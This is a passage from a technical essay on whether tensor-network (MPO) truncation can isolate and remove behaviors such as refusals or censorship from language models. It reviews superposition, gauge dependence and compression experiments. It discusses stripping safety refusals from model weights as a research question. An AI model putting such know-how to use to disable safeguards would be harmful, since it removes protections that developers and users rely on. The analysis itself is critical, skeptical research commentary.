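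[ 0.1   0   0   1.1 ]        [ 0    0    0   1 ]
```

The vector u becomes (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, which factors along the binary digits. The matrix uuᵀ is now a single Kronecker product, so its bond dimension falls from 4 to 1, and an exact MPO for it takes 8 numbers instead of 32. The bond dimension of W falls from 4 to 2. Its ordinary singular values are still 1.2, 1, 1 and 1, because reordering rows and columns doesn't change them.

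Reordering the neurons changes the singular values at the bonds, although changing the gauge does not. A localization claim that relies on those values can therefore hold in every gauge and still depend on the arbitrary order of the neurons. A simple test is to shuffle the hidden neurons, decompose the model again with the same settings, and check whether truncation removes the same behavior.

### Searching for a better order

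Some developers optimize the order of the rows and columns. *TQCompressor* (Abronin, Naumov and colleagues, 2024) compressed GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights, by replacing some of its matrices with Kronecker products. Its algorithm alternates between finding the best Kronecker product for the current order and finding the order that best fits that product. Finding the order is a standard assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and an exact algorithm solves it.

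In the compressed model's MLP matrices, the second factor of the Kronecker product was only 1 by 2, so each pair of adjacent columns had to be multiples of a single stored column, in the same ratio for every pair. Reordering the columns changes which ones are paired. With reordering, the compressed model had 81 million weights and reached a perplexity of 40.28 on WikiText-103 after retraining (lower is better). The same compression and retraining without reordering gave 40.97, and the original model scored 29.16. Reordering therefore reversed about 6% of the increase in perplexity, although retraining may have hidden part of its benefit. The search for a good order was approximate, so better orders may exist.

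Much larger gains are possible if one gives up on keeping neurons intact. Koike-Akino, Liu and Wang (2026), in *EinSort*, rearrange individual entries, as in this example:

```
[ 2  1 ]        [ 2  1 ]
[ 1  2 ]   →    [ 2  1 ]
```

Reversing only the second row changes the singular values from 3 and 1 to √10 and 0, so the rank falls from 2 to 1. Renumbering neurons cannot produce this rearrangement. The new matrix computes something different, so the model has to store the rearrangement and undo it before using the weights.

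When Koike-Akino and colleagues sorted all the entries of a value matrix from the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, the result was close to rank one. But recording the full rearrangement of a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix takes about 18.6 bits per weight, more than the 16 bits commonly used to store the weight itself. Their practical method sorts more coarsely and shares one rearrangement among several slices of a tensor. They tested it mainly on the KV cache, the attention keys and values a model keeps in memory while it generates text.

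They also proved that sorting does much the same to random numbers. If one draws the entries uniformly at random, sorts them and fills a large matrix row by row, the result is close to a matrix of rank 3 or less. The whole numbers from 1 to 9 show why:

```
[ 1  2  3 ]
[ 4  5  6 ]
[ 7  8  9 ]
```

Each entry is the sum of a number that depends only on its row and a number that depends only on its column, so the rank is 2. Low rank after a full sort is therefore no evidence that the model learned anything simple, because the complexity is now in the record of the sort. The same concern applies, less strongly, to searches over neuron orders. A fair control would run the same search on a random matrix of the same size.

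### Correlations between words

Hamreras and colleagues cite Lin and Tegmark (2016), among others, for the view that correlations in text follow a power law. Such correlations weaken with distance much more slowly than those in chains of spins with an energy gap, which decay exponentially.

Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, measured a quantity closer to entanglement. They cut passages from Wikipedia articles in two and estimated the mutual information between the parts, or how much one part reveals about the other. It initially grew as the length of the first part to the power 0.82, so doubling that length multiplied it by about 1.8. Under an area law, it would level off as the first part grew longer. The curves resembled those expected if every word in a passage were equally correlated with every other. The passages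 were at most 200 words long, and longer ones may follow different laws.

Power-law correlations between individual words are not enough to produce this result. In a toy model by Lu and colleagues, each word has one partner, and the probability that partners are a given distance apart is proportional to that distance to the power −α. Correlations follow a power law both when α = 2 and when α is about 1.18, but the mutual information grows only logarithmically in the first case, while the second reproduces the exponent of 0.82.

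Lu and colleagues conclude that one-dimensional tensor networks are poorly suited to long texts. Of the three image collections they studied, only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed clear signs of an area law. Hamreras and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST. If correlations in the data determine how well tensor networks work, MNIST was an unusually favorable test case.

None of this shows how well an MPO can store a language model's weights, because the chains are different. The sites are successive words in the text studies, but digits of row and column numbers in an MPO. An MLP multiplies every token's vector by the same matrices, and no index of those matrices corresponds to the token's position. We therefore can't infer from a strong correlation between words a hundred positions apart whether neurons 472 and 473 have similar weights.

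This is also a problem for the correlated-data argument. Hamreras and colleagues accept that tensor trains fit language data poorly. If weights inherit the correlation structure of their training data, language models should be poor candidates for MPOs, and if they don't, correlated data give no reason to expect small bond dimensions. A defender could reply that weights inherit some other structure, such as relations between concepts, but would then have to explain why that structure lines up with the order in which neurons are numbered.

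### What a good truncation preserves

If the singular values of trained weights did fall off as quickly as those of a ground state, dropping the small ones would be justified because the result would be almost the same as the original. Verstraete and Cirac point out that when the total of the dropped values is small, the truncated state reproduces the nonlocal properties of the original as well as local ones such as its energy. By analogy, a model truncated with similarly little loss should still refuse the requests it refused before, as well as write grammatically.

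The area law limits how many terms are large, but it doesn't connect any of them to a particular property of the system. It therefore gives no reason to expect truncation to remove one behavior and leave the others intact.

Good compression can conflict with removal, as the 4 by 4 layer shows. The table gives the factor by which the layer stretches each of four perpendicular inputs, before and after truncation to bond dimension 1. The inputs use the original numbering.

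| Input | Original layer | Truncated in the original order | Truncated after swapping positions 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 1), the direction u | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| (1, 0, 0, −1) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| (0, 1, −1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Squared error | 0 | 0.030 | 0.009 |

Truncation removes the special treatment of u when the neurons are in their original order. The swap does not change what the untruncated model computes, but the same truncation then leaves most of the special treatment in place. Truncating after the swap also gives a better approximation, with less than a third of the squared error, largely because it keeps more of the behavior. A developer who chose the neuron order for the best compression would therefore keep most of the unwanted behavior.

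To select terms by their effect on behavior, a developer has to remove them and measure the behavior directly. This is an ordinary ablation experiment, which the developer could run just as well on SVD terms or single neurons.

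## Why many behaviors can share the same weights

An SVD splits a matrix into perpendicular terms, and there can be no more of them than the matrix's smaller dimension. A model may have learned far more things than that, along directions that overlap. If so, no term in the SVD or at an MPO bond has to match anything the model learned.

### More features than dimensions

Researchers call a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French", a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then recover the list:

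h = Ex, x′ = ReLU(Eᵀh + b)

Here x holds the feature values, h is their compressed version, and each column of E is the direction that represents one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset. The researchers varied how sparse the features were, meaning how often each one was zero.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were sparser. When the features were almost always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Networks without the ReLU never did this and kept only as many features as they had dimensions, much as an SVD of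 the data would.

Superposition causes interference, because an active feature also produces a signal along every direction that overlaps with its own. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where two on-or-off features share one number, h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If only the first is on, h is 1, so the first readout is 1 and the second is ReLU(−1) = 0. The readouts fail only when both features are on, because the features cancel. If each is on independently for 1% of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the readouts capture about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout captures at most 50%, however rare the features are.

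In larger networks, a negative offset also suppresses small positive interference, though it weakens real signals too. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the room for extra features grows quickly.

Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, but it isn't the only one. Shi and colleagues point out that if two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though a rotation would separate the features perfectly. An SVD can sometimes find such a rotation, but it can't return directions that overlap because its directions are always perpendicular.

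### Three features in a plane

Consider three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2) and f₃ = (−½, −√3/2). Elhage and colleagues found this triangle among the arrangements their networks learned. Suppose a layer detects each feature and writes it back along the same direction, so that W = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ:

```
[ 1  0 ]     [  0.25  -0.43 ]     [ 0.25  0.43 ]     [ 1.5  0   ]
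[ 0  0 ]  +  [ -0.43   0.75 ]  +  [ 0.43  0.75 ]  =  [ 0    1.5 ]
```

The sum is 1.5I, which stretches every input equally. Both singular values are 1.5, so any two perpendicular directions form a valid SVD, and nothing in W identifies the original three features. W doesn't determine the number of features either, since five evenly spaced features with strength 0.6 each would give the same matrix, as would two perpendicular features with strength 1.5.

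Suppose a researcher learns f₁ from some other source and wants to remove it. The layer's response to f₁, measured along f₁, is 1.5. The f₁ term contributes 1, and the f₂ and f₃ terms contribute ¼ each, because each feature's overlap with f₁ is −½ and the overlap is squared. Subtracting f₁f₁ᵀ therefore leaves a third of the response in place and also weakens the other two features. Subtracting a larger multiple of f₁f₁ᵀ can remove the rest, but it weakens f₂ and f₃ further.

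| Edit | Response to f₁ | Response to f₂ or f₃ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Subtract f₁f₁ᵀ | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Subtract 1.5f₁f₁ᵀ | 0 | 1.125 |

Also strengthening the perpendicular direction (0, 1) could restore the responses to f₂ and f₃ to 1.5, but it would double the original interference between those two. No edit to W can remove f₁ and leave the layer's full outputs for f₂ and f₃ unchanged. The three vectors add up to zero, so f₁ = −f₂ − f₃, and any matrix that gives the same outputs as before for f₂ and f₃ must also give the same output for f₁. Only a nonlinear step can avoid this constraint. If the next layer has one ReLU neuron reading along each of the three directions, then whenever a single feature is active, only its own neuron fires. Deleting the first neuron then removes only the first feature, so isolation is possible at that point in the network if its neurons match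 the features.

A two-dimensional example exaggerates the damage to other features. In a stream 4,096 numbers wide with ten times as many features, all equally strong and evenly spread, W is 10I. Subtracting one feature's own term lowers its response only from 10 to 9. Deleting its whole direction removes its response entirely and lowers the other features' responses by about 0.02% each on average. A researcher who already knows the direction can therefore remove it with little average damage, although the SVD of W still can't be used to find it. Some features may lose much more than the average, because features that tend to occur together can have directions that overlap much more.

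### The same problem at a bond

TT-SVD takes its bond directions from SVDs of rearranged matrices, so they are perpendicular as well. The three vectors show the consequence in a case that should favor an MPO. Let A₁ = f₁f₁ᵀ, and likewise for A₂ and A₃, and let a 4 by 4 layer contain three behaviors:

W = A₁ ⊗ A₁ + A₂ ⊗ A₂ + A₃ ⊗ A₃

Each behavior is a single Kronecker product, with bond dimension 1. But A₁, A₂ and A₃, written as lists of four numbers, have pairwise inner products of ¼, and the SVD at the bond returns perpendicular lists, so its terms can't match the three behaviors. Its singular values are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The largest term is 0.75I, a blend of all three behaviors that scales every input equally. Truncating to bond dimension 1 keeps only this blend, which lowers each behavior's response to its own input by a third, from 1.125 to 0.75, without separating any of them from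 the others.

One remedy is to allow directions that aren't perpendicular and more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does.

### Shared computation

Layers also compute new features from old ones, and each neuron can take part in many of these computations. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a layer that computes, for every pair of yes-or-no inputs, whether both are on. They connected each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and set its offset to −1, so that it fires only when at least two of its inputs are on. A neuron connected to ten inputs contributes to the results for 45 pairs. To check one pair, the network averages the outputs of all the neurons connected to both inputs, so deleting a neuron slightly weakens many results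 without removing any.

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved a limit on such sharing in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. For certain families of logical tasks, a network with n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although it could store exponentially many. A layer has roughly n² weights, so the limit depends more on the number of weights than on the number of neurons.

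*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the idea from logic gates to whole small networks packed into a larger one. Errors in that construction grew too fast over several layers, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects this with a different one. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected theory with hand-coded weights and found a regime where it works, but that regime left little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

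These are designs, and training may not produce them. One trained network seemed to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes this. According to Shi and colleagues, the network's advantage disappeared once researchers removed an unintended mixing of inputs from the task. In a later experiment with a loss that punished large errors more heavily, a network did learn to share neurons among functions. Each function used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve functions.

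Entire models can also share the same weights. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) trained several models within one set of weights and could still retrieve each one separately.

### Evidence from language models

Language models must represent more than 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions, which is an obvious reason for them to use superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports strong superposition in four families of open models. In theory, the squared overlap between directions, and the loss that results from it, should be inversely proportional to the model's width. The measured loss fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. Shi and colleagues caution that the study treated each token as a feature and examined only the matrix that produces the model's output, so its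 results provide little evidence about the layers in between.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that when features overlap, the weights connecting them must overlap too, which creates weights that serve no purpose. In one of their toy models, useful and useless weights were similar in size, though they describe their results as preliminary.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found such connections in a trained one-layer model. They rewrote its 2.9 million weights as 331 million direct connections between tokens, learned features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favored "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the model's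 output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (a unit of prediction loss), far less than removing the same number chosen by size. This result counts against any method that ranks pieces of a model by magnitude. The researchers add that each direct connection is a product of several matrices, so deleting one doesn't correspond to any edit of the original weights.

The evidence on single neurons is mixed. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which deleting a neuron that detects French raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Larger models may spread such a feature over more neurons. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeated others' case study, using ordinary neurons instead of specially learned features, and got similar results. Overlap makes neurons harder to interpret, but some computations may still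 be traceable through them.

### A behavior added late in training

Superposition theory describes thousands of features that share a limited number of dimensions and are rarely active together. A refusal learned through fine-tuning may be different. It comes late, from intensive training on a narrow set of examples, and may amount to one strong, low-rank addition to the existing weights. The toy models offer some support for this, because they often gave the most important features their own dimensions. Political censorship is hard to classify because it matters a great deal during fine-tuning but applies to few of the questions users ask.

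In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-9B to refuse harmful requests using rank-16 updates that changed 0.19% of its parameters. They started the updates from directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into more directions than the activations have dimensions. The model reached a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 percentage points higher than after fine-tuning all the weights. Ordinary low-rank updates usually do worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overlap between safety-related directions and unrelated concepts.

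The result is good evidence that a low-rank update can install refusal, but ordinary fine-tuning may install it differently. Wang and colleagues also prove that the difference between the model's average activations on safe and unsafe answers captures only one of the directions involved. This would be true even without superposition, because that difference is a single vector.

Even a rank-one addition can be hard to find in the full weights. Suppose a 2 by 2 symmetric matrix has singular values 3 and 1, and fine-tuning adds a rank-one term whose direction is halfway between the matrix's two singular directions. If the term has strength 1, the top singular direction of the new matrix is 32 degrees from the term's direction. At strength 20, the gap is 3 degrees. In both cases, the difference between the new and old weights is exactly the added term, so subtracting it restores the old weights,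 whatever else overlaps with it.

The two views lead to different expectations for experiments:

| Experiment | If overlap dominates | If the behavior is a strong, low-rank addition |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the features inside a tensor-network layer | Most respond to several unrelated things | A few may match the behavior, if its directions suit the way the indices are split |
| Truncate a whole model | Many behaviors weaken together | The behavior outlasts weaker ones |
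| Take the SVD of the fine-tuning difference | Many terms each carry a little of the behavior | The first few terms carry nearly all of it |
| Remove those first few terms | The behavior partly survives, or other abilities suffer | The behavior disappears and little else changes |
| Allow more pieces than dimensions | Behaviors separate much better than with an SVD | There is little gain over an SVD of the difference |

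Both views could be right, since the original weights could contain many overlapping features while the fine-tuning difference is fairly simple. Neither view gives a reason to expect that dropping the smallest bond terms of the full weights would remove a refusal. If overlap dominates, those terms mix many behaviors. If the refusal is a strong addition, truncation should keep it. A weak addition might fall below the cutoff, but so would anything else the model had learned equally weakly.

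## Tests of what tensor-network layers encode inside

In the latest version of their paper, Hamreras and colleagues used their stack representation to inspect a small network that classifies handwritten digits. This is the most direct test of whether the features inside a tensor-network layer match anything recognizable.

### Bond features in a digit classifier

The researchers trained the network on MNIST from five random starting points. It contained an MPO layer with two cores and a bond dimension of 32, which gives 32 features to examine. For each image, they averaged over the indices outside the bond to get one activation per feature.

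They scored each feature by its "best-tail purity". They ranked the images by the feature's activation and looked at both ends of the ranking, because a very negative activation can be as informative as a very positive one. The purity of an end is the share of its images that show their most common digit, and the feature's score is the higher of the two purities. If each end held 100 images, a feature unrelated to the digits would score about 0.16. The bond features averaged 0.83, and several reached 1.00.

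In a second measurement, none of the 32 features was specific to a single digit at a response threshold of 1.0, although a score of 1.00 suggests a dedicated detector for one digit. The number of single-digit features depends on the threshold, which the researchers varied. With a stricter threshold, each feature counts as responding to fewer digits, so some features can be left with one digit and others with none.

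The two results are compatible because purity considers only the extremes. Suppose feature a responds only to sevens and feature b only to ones, and compare them with two mixtures of the same features:

| Image | a | b | (a + b)/√2 | (a − b)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Any other digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-tail purity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

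The last feature responds to two digits, yet its purity is perfect because they lie at opposite ends.

The example also shows a weakness of average purity, which can change even when the layer's function does not. The mixtures differ from a and b only by a rotation of the bond, which the next core can undo, so the layer can compute the same function with either pair. The average purity is 1.00 for a and b but 0.75 for the mixtures. The measured 0.83 therefore depends partly on the gauge in which training happened to finish.

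The experiment also involved no truncation. A bond dimension of 32 is the largest this layer could use, so the MPO could represent any matrix of its shape. One of its cores holds 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers and the other holds as many as the whole matrix, so the MPO is slightly larger than an ordinary layer. The test shows what features a network learns when a matrix is trained in this form, but not what truncation would remove.

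The control was an ordinary layer of the same width, and its features averaged 0.93. This doesn't prove that MPO features are worse, since averaging over the other indices may have blurred some of them and another gauge would give another score. But the MPO score of 0.83 is not evidence of an advantage for tensor networks, so Hamreras and colleagues now argue only that tensor networks expose more internal structure for researchers to study, not that it is more selective. Splitting an ordinary matrix in two with an SVD also exposes extra intermediate numbers, so even this narrower claim needs a comparison with simpler methods.

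A digit classifier is also a poor stand-in for a language model. It has only ten possible answers, each image has exactly one correct label, and 32 features are more than enough to give each digit its own. A language model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, and nobody has a complete list of those features to score purity against. Refusal is even harder to label because it depends on topic, wording and intent together. Purity also measures only correlation, so a bond feature could score 1.00 for sevens even if later layers did not use it.

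### The central tensor of a language model

In *Enabling Lightweight Fine-tuning for Pre-trained Language Model Compression*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2021) make a bolder claim about MPO cores, this time in language models. They split each weight matrix into a chain of five cores, calling the middle one the central tensor and the other four auxiliary tensors. In their account, the central tensor holds the matrix's main information, and training only the auxiliary tensors is enough to adapt the model to a new task. If they are right, an MPO would separate a model's general knowledge from what fine-tuning adds, which is close to what a developer needs to remove a refusal.

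They tested this on ALBERT, a compact language model with 11.6 million weights, using the nine language-understanding tasks of the GLUE benchmark. In the relevant comparison, they rewrote the matrices as MPOs without truncation, so the model initially computed the same function as the original.

| What they fine-tuned | Numbers trained | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| The original ALBERT | 11.6 million | 78.9 |
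| All five cores | 12.7 million | 80.3 |
| The four auxiliary tensors | 1.2 million | 80.4 |

Training less than a tenth of the parameters did not lower the score on average. The 0.1-point gain is too small to matter, since just rewriting the same starting model as MPOs changed the score by 1.4 points.

Parameter count alone can explain the first half of the claim, about the central tensor. If each row and column number of a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix is split into five digits with four values each, each pair of row and column digits has 16 possible values, and the untruncated bond dimensions are 16, 256, 256 and 16. The two outer cores then hold 256 numbers each, their neighbors 65,536 each, and the central core 1,048,576, as many as the original matrix. ALBERT's totals fit this pattern, since the MPO version has roughly the original 11.6 million numbers plus those in the auxiliary tensors.

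In an untruncated chain like this one, one can generally choose the gauge so that the auxiliary tensors only relabel indices. The central tensor is then the original matrix with its entries rearranged. It contains all of the original's information, but the same would be true for a matrix of random numbers, so this is not evidence of how training organized the model.

Liu and colleagues support their claim with entanglement entropy, reasoning that the bonds next to the central tensor have the largest dimensions and hence the largest entropy, so most of the information must be there. But a bond's dimension sets only a ceiling on its entropy. An identity matrix has zero entropy at every bond, while a random 1,024 by 1,024 matrix comes within about 1% of the ceiling at the bonds beside the central tensor. Each of these bonds also touches an auxiliary tensor, so its entropy doesn't show which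 side holds the information.

The second half of the claim, about fine-tuning, has some experimental support, but the result doesn't show where the model stores what it learned. Liu and colleagues were motivated by how little most weights change in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, to judge the sentiment of movie reviews, 73% of its attention and feed-forward weights changed by no more than 0.001. They speculated that the auxiliary tensors mainly encode such changes. However, 91% of the same weights changed by more than 0.0001, so the changes were small but widespread.

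Auxiliary tensors are well suited to making widespread changes, since every number in a core contributes to many weights. Liu and colleagues argue that a change to any core affects the whole chain, so training the central tensor or the auxiliary tensors should have almost the same effect. This helps explain why their method works, but it undermines the idea that a task is stored in either part. With the auxiliary tensors fixed, the central tensor of an untruncated chain can generally still produce any matrix, so training it alone could in principle reach every solution that training all five cores can. Successfully training one part is therefore no better evidence of where a task is stored than the successful edits in Hase and colleagues' experiment.

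The experiment also lacks the controls that would isolate the role of the MPO. The alternative that Liu and colleagues tried was to fine-tune only BERT's last layers:

| What they fine-tuned in BERT | Numbers trained | Movie-review sentiment | Paraphrase detection | Textual entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 31.5 million | 91.4 | 72.1 | 61.4 |
| Last three layers | 45.7 million | 91.9 | 76.5 | 67.2 |
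| Auxiliary tensors | 10.1 million | 92.6 | 84.3 | 70.8 |

The auxiliary tensors did better with far fewer parameters, so parameter count alone can't explain the result. But they are spread through the whole model, whereas the alternative leaves most layers unchanged. The gain could come from reaching every layer, which low-rank updates can also do without a tensor network. Attributing the gain to the MPO would require comparing the auxiliary tensors with the central tensor alone, and with an equally small set of parameters chosen at random across all layers. Liu and colleagues report neither comparison.

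Later work builds on the distinction but doesn't settle whether it holds. *Parameter-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Architecture for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) concerns models that send each token to a few of several parallel feed-forward networks, called experts. It gives all the experts the same central tensor but separate auxiliary tensors. Training still updates the central tensor at random steps. *Scaling Pre-trained Language Models to Deeper via Parameter-efficient Architecture* (2023) shares a central tensor across layers instead, and suggests adding low-rank updates when a task needs layers to differ more. Both designs show that a model can share most of its parameters. ALBERT already shares entire weight matrices across layers without an MPO, so successful sharing is weak evidence that a central tensor has a special role.

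### Tensorizing the whole function

Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025), in *Tensorization of Neural Networks for Improved Privacy and Interpretability*, doubt that rewriting a network layer by layer makes it easier to interpret, because this keeps the architecture and therefore the original difficulty of understanding what the network does. They instead convert the network's entire input-output function into a single tensor train.

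The algorithm needs only the network's outputs. It starts from a small set of sample inputs, recombines parts of them into new inputs, and records the network's output for each. From these results it builds a chain with one core for each input variable and one for the output. An index in this chain refers to something definite, such as a pixel or a sound frequency, which avoids the problem of arbitrary neuron numbering.

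The tensor-train copy can be inaccurate. One network classified 12 by 12 pixel versions of the MNIST digits with about 98% accuracy, but the tensor train built from 100 sample images disagreed with it on 20.7% of test images. The researchers attribute this partly to forcing a two-dimensional image into a one-dimensional chain.

Tensor-train conversion worked better on audio. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues trained small networks to classify voices as male or female from 500 frequency values, with about 82% accuracy. They varied the share of speakers with English and Canadian accents in the training data, although accent was irrelevant to the task. A simple classifier given only a network's weights identified the majority accent almost every time. After conversion to tensor trains and ten more rounds of training, the models were 78–80% accurate. The researchers then inserted random rotations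 and their inverses between the cores, and the same kind of classifier, given the resulting parameters, identified the majority accent only 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

The rotations changed only the gauge and left the models' answers unchanged, so an attacker who examined those instead of the parameters did as well after the scrambling as before, and could still often identify the accent when the training data were very unbalanced. The scrambling hid a trace of the training data from the classifier that read the cores, but did not remove it from the model's behavior. This partly protects privacy, and it also confirms that the entries of individual cores are a poor guide to behavior.

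The interpretability demonstration in the same paper avoids this problem, but it concerns a quantum state rather than a trained network. The AKLT state describes a row of magnetic particles and can be written exactly as a chain with bond dimension 2. Given the state's amplitudes for selected configurations, the algorithm recovered it exactly from as few as 12 samples, even for 500 particles. The researchers then computed a number whose sign identifies the state's phase, a physical category. This number doesn't depend on the remaining gauge freedom, and it was correct with only six samples, before the reconstruction was exact.

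Physicists already knew which number to compute and what its sign meant, but there is no comparable theory for identifying a refusal from the cores of a language model. Tarasov and colleagues describe one case in which a bond index has a known meaning. If the cores contain no negative numbers and satisfy certain normalization rules, a tensor train can represent a hidden Markov model, and the bond index is its hidden state. The cores of an ordinary weight matrix meet neither condition, so their bond values don't automatically stand for topics, grammatical roles or anything else.

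A developer could not use even a faithful tensor train of a language model's whole function to identify which weights to cut. The algorithm doesn't use the original weights, so two networks with the same outputs would produce the same tensor train, even if they stored what they had learned differently. A developer who found a refusal in the tensor train could edit it and use the edited version in place of the model, but would still have to search the original weights separately to find the refusal there.

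## What truncation does to language models in compression experiments

Truncation always degrades a language model to some extent. The localization claim depends on whether it impairs a few identifiable behaviors or slightly worsens everything the model does. Most researchers who truncated large models with tensor networks wanted to save memory, so they measured general ability, and often only after retraining.

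### CompactifAI

The censorship claim grew out of earlier work on compression. In *CompactifAI*, Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at Multiverse Computing, used MPOs to replace many of the weight matrices in LLaMA-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model. They say truncation keeps the most relevant correlations in a layer and discards the irrelevant ones. They call the method more "refined, controllable, and explainable" than methods such as pruning, which deletes parts of a model, and quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

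The researchers first lowered the bond dimension in different layers and tracked the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Layers in the early blocks were sensitive to this truncation, and the researchers advise against shrinking them below half their size. Layers from the middle onward could shrink to about a tenth of their size. The last matrix of each MLP was more sensitive than its neighbors, so they recommend leaving it uncompressed.

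They add that any dataset and metric could replace MMLU. A developer could therefore profile refusals in the same way, looking for layers where truncation changes refusals but not general knowledge. The paper doesn't include this experiment, which could localize refusals to layers but not to the terms within them.

After truncating the model, the researchers retrained it on general chat datasets for less than one full pass. They report a 70% cut in parameters and a 93% cut in memory, with accuracy falling by 2 to 3%. Part of the memory saving comes from quantization, since the original model stored each weight in 32 bits.

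| Test | Original, 27.1 GB | 4-bit quantization only, 3.4 GB | MPO, healed, 4.1 GB | Same, other layers in 4 bits, 2.1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 46.4 | 45.5 | 45.3 | 44.2 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 80.6 | 79.3 | 77.9 | 76.5 |
| Reading (BoolQ) | 79.8 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 76.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 19.0 | 19.0 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| Math (GSM8K) | 23.1 | 22.4 | 22.6 | 17.7 |

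Quantization alone produced a model that was smaller than the MPO version and scored higher on four of the five tests, though it kept all seven billion parameters and ran more slowly in the researchers' timings. Storing the MPO version's remaining layers in four bits lowered its math score by almost five points, while storing the whole original model in four bits lowered that model's score by 0.6. This suggests that truncation had made the model less tolerant of further error, which its earlier scores did not show.

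None of these tests measured refusals, and every MPO score comes from a healed model. In the peer-reviewed version of *CompactifAI*, Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues (2025) note that the loss before healing depends on the level of compression, but they give no figures. So the experiment provides no evidence about what truncation alone removed.

### PicoGPT and Minima

Two 2026 papers report similarly small losses, but neither fills this gap. In Javanmard and colleagues' study of PicoGPT, an MPO version with bond dimension 16 correctly predicted 51.6% of the next characters in Shakespeare, against 52.8% for the ordinary model, with 191,872 parameters instead of 1,020,224. But the researchers trained each MPO version only once, from random starting values, so the result concerns what an MPO can learn, not what a trained model loses when truncated.

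They measured truncation error separately, on a model with random weights, and report an average of 10.7% at bond dimension 16. That figure looks too low. If a 128 by 128 matrix of independent random numbers is split the same way, keeping 16 of the 64 singular values should leave an error of at least 65%. Either the weights were not random or the error measure differs from the one described.

*Minima* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) compressed Qwen3-32B from 32.0 to 20.8 billion parameters with a mixture of tensor formats, using a small neural network to predict which blocks of weights could tolerate compression. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 8.3 to 8.5, and MMLU fell from 64.1 to 63.3. Both scores were again measured after healing, which trained the model on general text and "a small set of downstream tasks" that the paper doesn't name. If those tasks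 resembled the benchmarks, the scores partly reflect that training.

The baseline is also odd. The uncompressed Qwen3-32B scores 80.5 on HellaSwag and 23.0 on GSM8K, within 0.05 points of the figures that Tomut and colleagues give for LLaMA-2 7B, a much older model less than a quarter of the size. Until someone explains the match, the table is weak evidence for any conclusion.

### Truncation with little repair

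In *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026), Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues report scores before and after retraining. They compressed GPT-J 6B and LLaMA 2 7B, starting near the middle of each model and compressing one additional block at a time. For attention they used a Tucker decomposition, a small central array with a matrix attached to each index. For the feed-forward matrices they used a tensor train with 12 cores and bond dimensions of at most 64. They then trained small low-rank updates for 100 steps as a light repair, keeping the compressed weights fixed.

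These are the results for six consecutive blocks of LLaMA 2 7B:

| Compressed matrices | Reduction in size | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.63 | – |
| Attention (Tucker) | 6.1% | 9.07 | 8.50 |
| Feed-forward (tensor train) | 12.3% | 12.51 | 10.98 |
| All (tensor train) | 18.3% | 14.97 | 12.76 |

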